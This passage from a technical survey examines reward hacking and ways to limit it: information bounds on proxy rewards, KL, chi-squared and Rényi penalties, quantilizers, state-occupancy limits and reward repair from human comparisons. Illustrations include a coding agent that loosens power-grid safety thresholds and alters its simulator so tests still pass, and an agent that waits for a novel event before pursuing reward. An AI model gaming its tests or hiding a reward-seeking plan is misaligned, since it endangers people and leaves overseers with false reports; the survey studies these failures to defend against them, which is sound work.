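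The researchers expect the primordial value to be much lower. Simple or random behaviour mostly leaves the world as it is, but a very capable agent can reach extremely unusual outcomes, few of which suit people. They set a safety threshold between the two values and treat expected performance below it as catastrophic.

To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least D/a of information about the true reward. The quantity a measures attainability. For any outcome, attainability is the chance that a capable agent aiming for it would succeed, averaged over the environments that the designer considers possible, and a is the highest such chance for any outcome. If rewards are at most 1, D is

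t log(t/v) + (1 − t) log((1 − t)/(1 − v)),

where t is the safety threshold and v is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward behind it. This is the same expression that limits how common a rare output can become under a divergence budget.

A simplified case shows where the bound comes from. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, with a reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of 0. The outcomes fall into a million groups, and chance decides which one is attainable. The designer has to write the proxy before knowing which group that is. Without any information, the outcome the proxy ranks highest in a group has a one-in-1,000 chance of being safe. Raising this to one in two takes about 4 bits. (This case doesn't need the extra half standard deviation.) Information about one group doesn't help with the others, so the designer needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

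Supplying the required 4 million bits through human comparisons alone would take at least 4 million comparisons, because one choice between two outputs conveys at most one bit. Aouad and colleagues' largest experiment used 300,000 comparisons. However, a reward model built on a language model also learns about human values from pretraining text, and the bound does not show how much of the requirement that text could meet.

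### The coding agent

The researchers illustrate the problem with a coding agent that works on software for an electricity network and has a proxy reward for reducing outages. Some outages happen because protective systems shut down when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens those thresholds, which reduces outages but increases the risk of a catastrophic blackout. It then changes the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

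A designer who discovers this can change the reward to rule it out, but cannot list every other dangerous way to gain reward. An outcome in this example includes all future requests for code, the data the software receives, and the logs from testing and use. The researchers suggest that describing just one outcome might take terabytes. Any exact outcome is also very unlikely to be attainable, so the proxy would need safe alternatives for perhaps millions or billions of cases. These figures are illustrative rather than estimates from a real system.

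The largest figures depend on the theorem's assumption that each outcome's true reward is independent of every other's, so that learning that one future is safe gives no information about a nearly identical one. But people and reward models do generalise. For example, a single rule against disabling safety equipment covers a vast number of futures.

The researchers therefore extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that all have the same reward. The extended theorem depends on whether the agent can reach at least one member of a group, rather than one exact outcome. They argue that this makes little difference if similar outcomes are about equally attainable. In their simplest version, the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, so a group is no easier to reach than any one of its members.

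This is plausible for a narrow group of almost identical futures, but less plausible for a broad group. An agent can almost always reach some future in which the electricity stays on and the safety systems still work, even if it cannot reach most of the exact futures that fit this description. If *a* is close to 1, the requirement in the simplified case drops from 4 million bits to about 4. The extension also assumes that the agent already knows which outcomes belong together, and teaching it this may be the hard part. The bound is strong evidence against a proxy that must specify safe outcomes one by one, but weaker evidence against a proxy that captures broad and reliable categories.

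### The Goldilocks result

The March paper also proves a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' law. With a suitable limit on the agent's capability, even a proxy that contains very little information can lead to better results than the contemporary value. The limit is a KL penalty that keeps the agent close to a random choice among the best uninformed policies. The result requires only that those policies have some chance of differing in true quality.

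The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus random noise. Shrinking the multiple makes the information in the proxy as small as one likes. Under a strong KL penalty, with strength λ, optimisation changes the average true reward by approximately

covariance of proxy and true reward / λ,

where the covariance is taken across the policies that the agent started with. The noise is unrelated to the true reward and adds nothing to the covariance on average. What remains is positive, so a small enough amount of optimisation helps.

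Gans's three-output example behaves the same way. The covariance under its base policy is 0.0097, so a penalty of 0.1 should raise the mean true reward by about 0.097. The actual gain is 0.081. With a penalty of 0.01, the formula predicts 0.97, but the actual gain is only 0.041 because the harmful third output has become much more common. The formula describes the first step well, but not strong optimisation.

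Goldilocks' law supports using limits, contrary to the most pessimistic reading of the other results. But it shows only that a useful proxy and a suitable limit exist, and the gain may be tiny. It does not show how to find the limit or imply that every proxy has one.

An example from *When Is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?* shows how a proxy can fail from the start. An agent controls two railway switches, so there are four possible states.

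| State of the switches | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent's values are right for three of the four states, but full optimisation still causes a crash. If all four states are equally likely at first, the covariance is −0.01, so even slight optimisation makes things worse. If the crash state has an initial probability of 1% and the other three are equally likely, the covariance is about +0.04, and slight optimisation helps. A useful limit therefore depends on the starting policy as well as the proxy, and no single number of nats can suit every case.

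### Measuring catastrophe against the status quo

In their November paper, Marklund and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the March definition. The definition measured catastrophe partly by what a highly capable agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. Such an agent might well do great harm, but whether it would depends on facts about the environment that are not obvious, and a definition should not rely on them.

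The November paper uses two new reference values. The baseline value is the expected true reward if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the expected true reward of a future that has nothing to do with what people want. Marklund and colleagues draw this future from the probability distribution over futures that the shortest computer program can describe, and require it to be independent of the true reward.

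Performance counts as η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if it is no higher than

baseline value − η × (baseline value − orthogonal value).

A robot that knocks over a vase performs slightly below the baseline, so η is close to zero. At η = 1, the agent has in effect undone everything that made the world better than an arbitrary one. In the paper's artificial grid world, past human activity has moved the state close to a good location, and people would keep improving the state without the agent. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting state and 3.7 from later improvement. The orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that scores 7 is about 0.1-catastrophic and one that scores 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic.

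The building game Minecraft illustrates the scale. Suppose a player has spent a long time building a city. A world of randomly placed blocks would almost certainly contain no city, so the player would lose nearly everything of value. But it would also be very unlikely to contain the player's worst nightmare, such as a city of giant spiders. Marklund and colleagues want this middle level because people usually worry that misaligned AI would destroy things as a side effect of pursuing another goal, not that it would try to cause the most harm.

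The new definition is not evidence that catastrophe is more or less likely, and the paper does not prove a new version of the information bound. Under the March theorem's assumption of independent rewards, the primordial and orthogonal values should be equal, because any outcome chosen without information about the true reward has the same expected value. In a more realistic world they could differ, and someone would then have to show separately that a capable agent with a poor proxy performs as badly as the orthogonal value. The older definition partly assumed this.

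Marklund and colleagues also note that one cannot tell from hackability alone whether the resulting policy is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. A policy can be far from the best possible and still be much better than having no AI system. Comparing the policy with a baseline distinguishes these cases, much as a conservative bandit algorithm compares its losses with those of the policy already in use.

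### Full optimisation and near-perfect proxies

Most of these results describe an agent that optimises its proxy completely, or what happens as optimisation grows without limit, but real training stops long before that. According to the March paper, developers often stop training early and deploy the system with frozen parameters, so it does not explicitly optimise an objective in use. Some researchers worry that it may still behave as though it did. The paper does not settle when frozen systems are safe.

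The kind of error a proxy is likely to have also matters. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* proves that a proxy can match human values almost everywhere in a continuous world and still be catastrophic under unlimited optimisation. The proof adds a spike to the proxy at the worst possible state, so narrow that a test on sampled states would probably miss it but an unlimited optimiser would find it. In *When Is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, the authors concede that this proxy is not very natural and that they have not shown how likely training is to produce one.

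A stricter condition does prevent the worst failures. Suppose the proxy differs from the true reward by at most c for every possible outcome. The outcome with the highest proxy reward then has a true reward within 2c of the best, because the proxy can overrate the chosen outcome by at most c and underrate the best one by at most c. The authors doubt that any developer could guarantee this, since a larger error on even one outcome would break the condition. Developers can measure average accuracy, but it doesn't provide the same protection.

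### Changing the proxy over time

The theorems' most questionable assumption is that the proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine what happens when a person can replace it at regular intervals or switch the agent off. If the agent may destroy any amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. The outlook is much better if all the resources the agent takes from omitted attributes go to attributes in the proxy.

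In that case, the person can choose a proxy made up of the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource. Optimising it raises the true reward for a while, and the person replaces it when other attributes become more valuable. In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement are the right attributes to start with, but the person should replace the proxy by the time all four attributes reach 5.

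Keeping omitted attributes constant also prevents the harm, although it is hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed. In the model, combining the two methods leads to the best possible state. At each step, the proxy covers the attributes with the most and the least utility per unit of resource, and the agent leaves the others unchanged.

This supports the reply that the pessimistic results describe a practice developers do not follow. Developers limit optimisation with early stopping and divergence budgets, collect new comparisons, and withdraw bad releases. OpenAI, for example, replaced the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days. A system whose proxy changes in response to its failures is closer to the version of the model in which the true reward keeps improving.

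The March paper partly accepts this reply. It recommends both limiting capability and continually learning what people want, and says that learning during use should reduce the burden of getting the proxy right in advance. The likely answer to this reply is that both remedies have drawbacks. A limit on capability also makes the system less useful, which gives developers a reason to loosen it. Corrections help only if someone notices the problem in time to act. In the electricity example, the altered simulator would keep producing good test results until the blackout.

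Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's formal guarantee holds only if the agent changes the world slowly relative to how often a person corrects it, and does not interfere with the person's ability to make corrections. A recommendation system that changes a little each week may well meet both conditions, but an agent that can rewrite its own tests may meet neither, even if its developer replaces the reward model every month.

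## Does a small KL divergence limit the harm?

A cap on KL divergence limits how common a rare kind of output can become. Whether it also limits harm depends on how much damage one such output can do and how far its proxy reward can exceed its true reward. A tiny divergence is sometimes enough to make the proxy reward unrelated to the true reward, and researchers have proposed other limits for such cases.

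### Large proxy gains at almost no divergence

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, as with financial returns. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the base policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward with a KL divergence from the base policy arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the base policy, but very occasionally gives an output with an enormous proxy reward.

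Suppose the chance of a proxy score above t is 1/t², for any t of at least 1. The mean score is then 2, and one output in 100 million scores above 10,000. Now move 0.1% of the probability to those outputs. Each scores over 10,000, so the mean must rise by at least about 10. It actually rises by about 20, because scores above 10,000 average 20,000. The KL divergence is

0.001 log(0.001 / 10⁻⁸) + 0.999 log(0.999 / (1 − 10⁻⁸)) ≈ 0.0105 nats.

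The same gain costs even less with rarer outputs.

| Scores above | Share of outputs moved there | Gain in mean proxy score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 20 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 0.0105 |
| 1 million | 0.001% | 20 | 0.00015 |
| 100 million | 0.00001% | 20 | 0.000002 |

Each time the threshold rises a hundredfold, the policy needs outputs above it only a hundredth as often to raise the mean score by the same amount. Higher-scoring outputs are rarer to begin with, so each use adds more to the divergence, but this increase is only logarithmic. If the policy instead used the full 0.0105 nats of divergence on outputs scoring above 100 million, the mean would rise by about 75,000. With normally distributed scores, the same divergence could raise the mean by at most 0.145 standard deviations.

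### What happens to the true reward

If the true reward has light tails, a tiny divergence can barely change its mean. The policy in the example therefore gains 20 points of proxy reward but almost no true reward. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the policy ends up about as good as the base policy.

A small divergence does limit the harm in that sense. Only one output in a thousand has changed, so if true rewards lie between 0 and 1, their mean cannot fall by more than 0.001. But the theorem also applies to losses, so if the harm from single outputs is heavy-tailed, a policy can do unlimited expected harm with almost no divergence. A small KL divergence is therefore reassuring for a system whose worst output is a bad summary, but much less so for an agent that could delete a company's records.

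Results are much better when the proxy's error has light tails and is independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward also has no upper bound, the true reward of the KL-penalised optimum grows without limit as the penalty weakens. This extends Gao, Schulman and Hilton's finding that independent normal noise cannot make the true reward fall.

Independence is a strong condition, but natural weaker conditions are not enough. Suppose the true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy equals the true reward except when the true reward is within one standard deviation of its mean. In that range, the proxy has added normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The noise averages zero at every level of true reward, and its tails are light. Yet a proxy score above 6 is more than a million times as likely to come from the noisy range as from an output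 whose true reward is above 6. The very highest scores therefore come almost entirely from the noisy range, where the true reward never exceeds 1, so the mean true reward no longer grows without limit as selection gets stricter.

### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Nobody can observe a reward model's errors without knowing the true reward, so Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models, Starling with 7 billion parameters and a smaller one with 1.4 billion. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, but an outlier made it unclear whether Starling's were. On 16,000 sequences written by a chat model, which are closer to what a real base policy produces, Starling's scores also looked roughly normal.

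Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. A policy that used the best of these sequences 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of mean reward. The theorem describes exploits that would gain far more reward with far less divergence.

This is reasonable evidence that these two models are not dangerously heavy-tailed, but it is not conclusive, because the search covered very few of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Other rewards, such as the profit of a trading agent, may be heavy-tailed by nature. A developer can remove the tail by putting an upper bound on the reward, as Fu and colleagues did, but a trading agent with bounded rewards would have no incentive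 to keep a very large loss from growing.

True performance should not fall under optimisation if a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent, but it did fall in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, and that the features that earn undeserved reward also make outputs worse. Another possibility is that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones. If the first explanation is right, light tails alone do not make a KL limit safe.

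The theorem shows that a bad policy exists, but not that training will find it. In the worked case, a million outputs sampled from the base policy have about a 1% chance of including a score above 10,000. Such a score would be thousands of times the average and easy to spot in the training log. Kwa and colleagues expect that penalised training would more often raise both the reward and the divergence. The danger is greater if the policy can work out where the extreme rewards are without first finding them by chance.

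### Capping how much more likely an output can become

KL divergence and its main alternatives all use the ratio w = p(y)/b(y), the probability of an output under the new policy divided by its probability under the base policy. KL divergence averages the logarithm of w, so it can stay small even when some outputs become far more likely. In the worked case, training has made the extreme outputs 100,000 times as likely as before, but the natural logarithm of 100,000 is only 11.5.

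| Measure | Formula, averaging over the new policy's outputs | Value in the worked case |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Average of log w | 0.0105 |
| Chi-squared divergence | Average of w, minus 1 | 100 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | Log of the average of w | 4.6 |
| Rényi divergence of order 3 | Half the log of the average of w² | 8.1 |
| Largest ratio | Highest w for any output | 100,000 |

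These values are on different scales, so comparing how they change is more useful. As the threshold in the earlier table rises from 100 to 100 million, the KL divergence falls by a factor of about 300,000, the chi-squared divergence stays near 100, and the largest ratio grows from 1,000 to a billion.

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, caps the largest ratio. It ranks outputs by proxy reward and draws at random from the top 1/k of the base policy's probability. No output can then become more than k times as likely as before. If h(y) is the harm done by an output and is never negative, the expected harm satisfies

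Σ p(y) h(y) ≤ k Σ b(y) h(y).

The new policy therefore does at most k times as much expected harm as the base policy, however wrong the proxy or heavy the tails. In the worked case, a quantilizer with k = 100 draws outputs that score above 10, with a mean score of 20. Only one in a million of its outputs scores above 10,000.

In Gans's three-output example, a quantilizer that draws from the top 51% achieves a mean true reward of 0.880, compared with 0.862 under the best KL penalty. It never gives the second output and gives the harmful third output only 3.9% of the time. The fraction matters, because drawing from the top 2% would always give the third output.

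Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. It selects one of n draws, so no output can become more than n times as likely as it is in a single draw. Along with its smaller KL divergence, this is a reason to expect it to do less damage than reinforcement learning.

Limiting every output to at most k times its probability under the base policy restricts rare good outputs as much as rare bad ones. This cap also limits the KL divergence to log k, so a policy that needs a divergence of 30 nats needs a k of at least 10 trillion. With k that large, the guarantee about harm is useless unless the base policy almost never does anything harmful.

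### Chi-squared penalties

A chi-squared penalty discourages large ratios without forbidding them. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) studies an objective that subtracts λ times the average of the ratio w from the average reward. For rewards between 0 and R, adding this penalty to a KL penalty of the same strength keeps the ratio below roughly 1 + R/λ, whereas the KL penalty alone allows roughly e^(R/λ). With R = 1 and λ = 0.05, these limits are 21 and 485 million.

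The chi-squared divergence is a natural choice because it shows how far a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. The average error on the new policy's outputs equals the average of w times the error on the base policy's outputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

√(1 + chi-squared divergence) × root-mean-square error under the base policy.

If the typical error is 0.1 and the divergence is 3, for example, the average error under the new policy is at most 0.2.

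The inequality gives no bound when the mean squared error is infinite, as it would be if the scores in the worked case were all error. A policy with a chi-squared divergence of 1 could then in theory raise the mean score without limit, but it would have to use scores as high as 10¹⁰⁰ to gain about 21 points, so the weakness hardly matters in practice. With a slightly lighter tail, such as 1/t³, the gain has a finite limit.

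Huang and colleagues use this property to prove a guarantee for learning from n human comparisons. The trained policy's true reward is lower than that of any chosen comparison policy by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is the average ratio w for the comparison policy. The base policy has C = 1, so with enough data the trained policy cannot be much worse than the base policy. The guarantee assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the set of possible policies includes the penalised optimum, and that the developer sets λ well, though Huang and colleagues do not know how to find the best λ from data.

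The χPO method changes one line of DPO, replacing log w with w + log w. An experiment compared the two on the Reddit summary task with a 1-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4o to judge how often each policy beat a baseline.

| λ | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
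| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At DPO's usual setting, in the first row, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error. The benefit of χPO is that a poorly chosen setting does much less damage. Part of this comes from stronger restraint, since χPO stayed closer to the base policy at the same λ. χPO still overoptimised, and its win rate fell to 48% after four passes with the stronger penalty.

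### Rényi penalties

Rényi divergence lets the developer choose how much weight to give large values of the probability ratio w. For an order α above 1, it is the logarithm of the average of w^(α−1), divided by α − 1. As α approaches 1, it becomes KL divergence. At infinite order, it is the logarithm of the largest ratio, which a quantilizer caps.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, derive the best policy under a Rényi budget. Except when the budget is large enough to allow only the highest-scoring outputs, it is

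p(y) ∝ b(y) × max(r(y) − t, 0)^(1/(α−1)),

where the budget determines the threshold t. Outputs that score below t disappear, and the rest gain probability as a power of their excess score instead of exponentially. In the three-output example with α = 2 and t = 0.48, the excesses of the first and third outputs are 0.14 and 0.16. The third output therefore gains only 1.14 times as much as the first, and the mean true reward is 0.878.

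Zhang and colleagues also prove that a fixed Rényi budget keeps the gain in proxy reward finite for many heavy-tailed rewards. They assume that the chance of a reward more than t from its base-policy mean shrinks at least as fast as e^(−(t/K)^θ), up to a constant factor, for some K and θ. With divergence D, the gain is then at most

C × (2^(1/θ) × (D + c)^(1/θ) + 2),

where C is the scale of the rewards and c depends on α and θ. Values of θ below 1 cover tails heavier than exponential. The bound does not shrink to zero with D, so it rules out unlimited gains without showing that a small budget means a small gain. It also limits the proxy reward and says nothing directly about the true one.

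Power-law tails such as 1/t² are too heavy for this theorem, but Hölder's inequality, a generalisation of Cauchy–Schwarz, still limits the mean score when the Rényi divergence used has an order above 2. At order 3, the mean score in the worked case is at most 2.52 × e^(2D/3), where D is the Rényi divergence. Limiting D to 0.01 nats therefore keeps the mean below 2.54, whereas limiting the KL divergence to 0.01 nats still allows an arbitrarily high mean.

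To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with artificially heavy-tailed rewards. They raised each proxy score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. The eighth power turns a score of 2 into 256 and a score of 3 into 6,561, without changing which output ranks higher. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference policy. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, that score rose and levelled off.

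In another experiment, a policy learned to produce token sequences that exploited an 8-billion-parameter reward model. This method can produce nonsense that scores very highly. Scores from a separate reward model rose and then fell under the KL penalty, but levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4.

Both results favour the Rényi penalties, but the researchers used the same penalty strength throughout. Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so higher orders restrained the policy more strongly. A stronger KL penalty might have closed some of the gap.

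### Limits on the states an agent reaches

All these limits can miss harm that builds up over many steps if they compare only the actions taken in each state. *Correlated Proxies* gives the example of a simulated system that controls a diabetic patient's insulin, with a proxy reward that favours lower costs. Giving slightly less insulin each time keeps the system's actions close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

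The proposed solution is to limit the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, which record the states they reach as well as the actions they take. Suppose the proxy has correlation r with the true reward under the base policy. If both gains are in units of their base-policy standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)).

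The bound follows from splitting the standardised proxy into r times the true reward and an uncorrelated part with standard deviation √(1 − r²). Moving to the new policy can raise the average of the uncorrelated part by at most that standard deviation times the square root of the divergence. Subtracting this maximum from the proxy gain and dividing by r gives the bound. *Correlated Proxies* also shows that almost no limit on actions alone can provide such a guarantee.

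The paper tests the idea in five settings, including a traffic simulator in which the proxy is average speed. Without any limit, self-driving cars learned to block the motorway's slip roads, which kept motorway traffic moving quickly while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic control | Glucose (thousands) | Chat | Watering robot |
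|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |

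For glucose, the improvement came almost entirely from including states, while the watering robot also needed the chi-squared divergence. In single-turn chat, the system gives one reply and stops, so the two kinds of limit are identical. The chi-squared penalty did slightly better there, but the difference is within the variation between runs. Including states should matter more for language models that hold long conversations or use tools, but these experiments did not test that.

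The results are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each penalty's strength using the true reward. Nobody can calculate an occupancy divergence exactly in a large environment, so the method estimates it with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart.

### Preparing for the worst reward that fits

The bound in *Correlated Proxies* is valid but looser than it needs to be. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst case exactly. They consider every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable one. With a proxy gain of P standard deviations, the guaranteed true gain is

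rP − √(1 − r²) × √(chi-squared divergence − P²).

The P² appears because some of the divergence went into raising the proxy itself, and only the rest can add error.

In the three-output example, r is 0.88. For the quantilizer that draws from the top 51%, the earlier bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.091 and the exact bound guarantees at least 0.132. The actual gain is 0.137. For a policy that always gives the third output, the exact bound allows a loss of up to 0.343, which equals the actual loss.

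In tests on the same five settings, the new method had better worst-case rewards than the occupancy method and similar true rewards. The first result is unsurprising, since the new method optimises the worst case. A more useful finding is that the original occupancy method had trained its discriminator too little, so its policies sometimes reached states the base policy never visited. Training the discriminator for longer greatly reduced this.

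The main practical difficulty is choosing r. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it, and they used a search to select values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. If the real correlation is lower than the chosen r, the guarantee no longer holds.

Another approach assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. This makes the worst case less extreme and easier to interpret, but performance dropped when the true reward included a feature the developer had left out.

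### Staying close to an imitation of someone trustworthy

How well a limit on KL divergence contains harm depends on the base policy it is measured from. A language model's base policy predicts what people would write, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can stay close to this prediction without staying close to what people would actually write.

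Suppose a trusted person would never take some action, but an imitator gives it a probability of 0.5% because it has too little data to rule the action out. The imitator is still a good one, since the person's behaviour diverges from its predictions by only about 0.005 nats. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly, and so takes the action 0.5% of the time, has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, who never takes that action.

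The problem is worst in new situations. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could explain the person's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that fits the data, a slightly longer one behaves the same way until an unprecedented event, then tries to maximise reward. Both fit the data equally well, so if the change takes 100 extra bits to describe, the imitator still gives the second program about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the first.

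An agent can therefore wait for the event and then switch to the reward-seeking plan with a total KL divergence of about 100 bits, or 69 nats, over its whole lifetime. Over a million actions, that averages 0.00007 nats per action.

More training data helps very little. As the imitator's training data covers more events, the simplest event still missing from it takes longer to describe, but the length of that description grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

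The argument concerns an idealised imitator and an agent capable enough to find the plan. To get some evidence about real systems, the researchers fine-tuned a language model with a KL penalty towards Mixtral, an open model. Mixtral rarely assigns very low probability to simple behaviour, and the trained model exploited this. The researchers describe the results as bad but not catastrophic. This supports the claim about imitators, but does not show that a current model would wait for an unusual event and then exploit it.

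If the imitator assigns a harmful plan a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a KL limit of 10 nats still allows the agent to follow it about 15% of the time. If the agent's probability of following the plan is instead capped at e¹⁰ times the imitator's, it stays below one in 10²⁵. This cap cannot help if the imitator assigns the plan a fairly high probability.

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator instead, so that it asks a person for help when it is uncertain. In theory this solves the problem, but the ideal version can't be computed, and nobody has yet tested an approximation.

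### Measuring which limit suits a reward

To choose among these limits, a developer needs to know how the proxy's error changes as outputs become rarer under the base policy. To measure this, the developer would collect outputs from the base policy and from policies optimised to several strengths, with extra samples of the highest-scoring outputs. Judges who had no part in training the reward model would then assess them. Weighting the results by 1/w would show how often each size of error occurs under the base policy.

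| What the measurements show | Limit that suits the reward |
|---|---|
| Error has light tails and is unrelated to quality | KL divergence |
| Error has light tails but is larger on poor outputs | No divergence limit is enough alone, so correct the reward |
| Chance of an error above t falls like 1/t^a, with a above 2 | Chi-squared divergence |
| The same, with a above 1 but no more than 2 | Rényi divergence of order above a/(a − 1), or a ratio cap |
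| Similar actions lead to very different states | A limit on states as well as actions |

Testing only samples from the base policy would not be enough. A test on 30,000 sequences reveals almost nothing about outputs that occur once in 100 million, but a policy can make such outputs common with a KL divergence from the base policy of about 18 nats, which is within the range of ordinary reinforcement learning.

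A direct trial would also help. The developer would train policies from the same base with the same reward but under different limits, adjust each limit until all the policies had the same proxy gain, and then compare their true rewards. If the developer set the limits without looking at the true reward, the trial would test what developers can achieve in practice.

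## Does limiting exploration keep the reward's errors hidden?

A limit on divergence keeps the policy away from errors in the reward that lie far from its usual behaviour. It may also keep the developer from finding those errors, because nobody can judge outputs that the policy never produces.

Supporters of containment argue that an error does no harm while the policy cannot reach it, so the developer need not know about it. Supporters of exploration answer that an undiscovered error restricts how far the policy can improve, and becomes dangerous as soon as someone loosens the limit on exploration.

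Suppose the reward model overrates a kind of output that the base policy produces one time in a million. If people judge 200,000 of the base policy's outputs, there is an 82% chance that they see no examples. If training is allowed to make any output up to 100 times as likely, the trained policy could produce this kind one time in 10,000, and people judging 200,000 of its outputs would see about 20 examples. But the policy's users would also encounter the error up to 100 times as often.

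### Sandboxes and real users

That trade-off is much less severe in a sandbox, such as a simulator or a set of replies that only paid labellers read. A bad output there does little harm beyond taking up the time needed to judge it. A developer can keep a tight limit on the released policy while another copy explores freely in the sandbox.

This answers much of the objection for chatbots, as long as labellers can recognise a bad reply. It helps less when the result can be learned only from real use. For example, a payments company can find out whether a bank will approve a transaction only by submitting it. The people who supply the information are then also the ones harmed by the mistakes.

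### Repairing a reward by comparison

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, explore in simulators to find a proxy's errors. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), starts with a proxy that someone has written by hand and a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. It keeps the proxy and learns a correction g:

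corrected reward = proxy reward + g.

In each round, the developer trains a policy against the corrected reward, with no limit on its distance from the reference policy. People compare runs of the new policy with runs of the reference policy, and the developer refits g to all the comparisons so far.

If people prefer the reference run but the proxy scores the other run higher, g could raise the reference run's score or lower the other's. PBRR favours lowering the other run's score, because hand-written proxies usually fail by overrating something. It penalises corrections to runs that people preferred, and to pairs that the proxy already ranked correctly. These penalties weaken as comparisons accumulate, so the method can still repair a proxy that underrates something.

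The following example, with invented numbers, is modelled on two in the paper. The reference policy always chooses D.

| Option | Proxy reward | True reward, case 1 | True reward, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The first policy chooses A. People prefer D, so the correction lowers A's score below D's, and the next policy chooses B. In case 1, B is the best option, and one comparison was enough to find it. In case 2, people prefer B to D, which agrees with the proxy, so the correction doesn't change and no policy ever tries C. PBRR has found the error that made the policy worse than the reference, but not the one that keeps it from being the best.

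### What PBRR guarantees

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The policy is optimal for the corrected reward, so each of its runs scores at least as high under that reward as any reference run. The corrected reward also matches every human judgement comparing the policy's runs with reference runs, so the true ranking must be the same.

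The proof assumes that people make no mistakes, that they judge a run by how far its actions fall short of the best possible ones, and that they compare every run the two policies can produce. Even then, the guarantee is modest, because a developer who kept the reference policy would have the same guarantee.

Another variant explores deliberately. When comparing the current policy with the reference would reveal too little, it compares the two plausible policies whose difference is most uncertain. Its regret, the total reward lost compared with always using the best policy, grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. This guarantee requires a run's true reward to be a weighted sum of known features.

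The researchers left the added exploration out of their main experiments because it is impractical to compute for complex rewards. They also report that including it sometimes gave worse results.

### What the PBRR experiments found

The tests used simulations of traffic, pandemic control, insulin treatment and a robot that waters tomatoes, much like those in *Correlated Proxies*. A program generated the preferences from the true reward. PBRR matched or beat every alternative in all four settings, and its policies beat the reference policies. In every setting except traffic, its lead over each alternative was statistically significant in at least one round, with nine runs per method.

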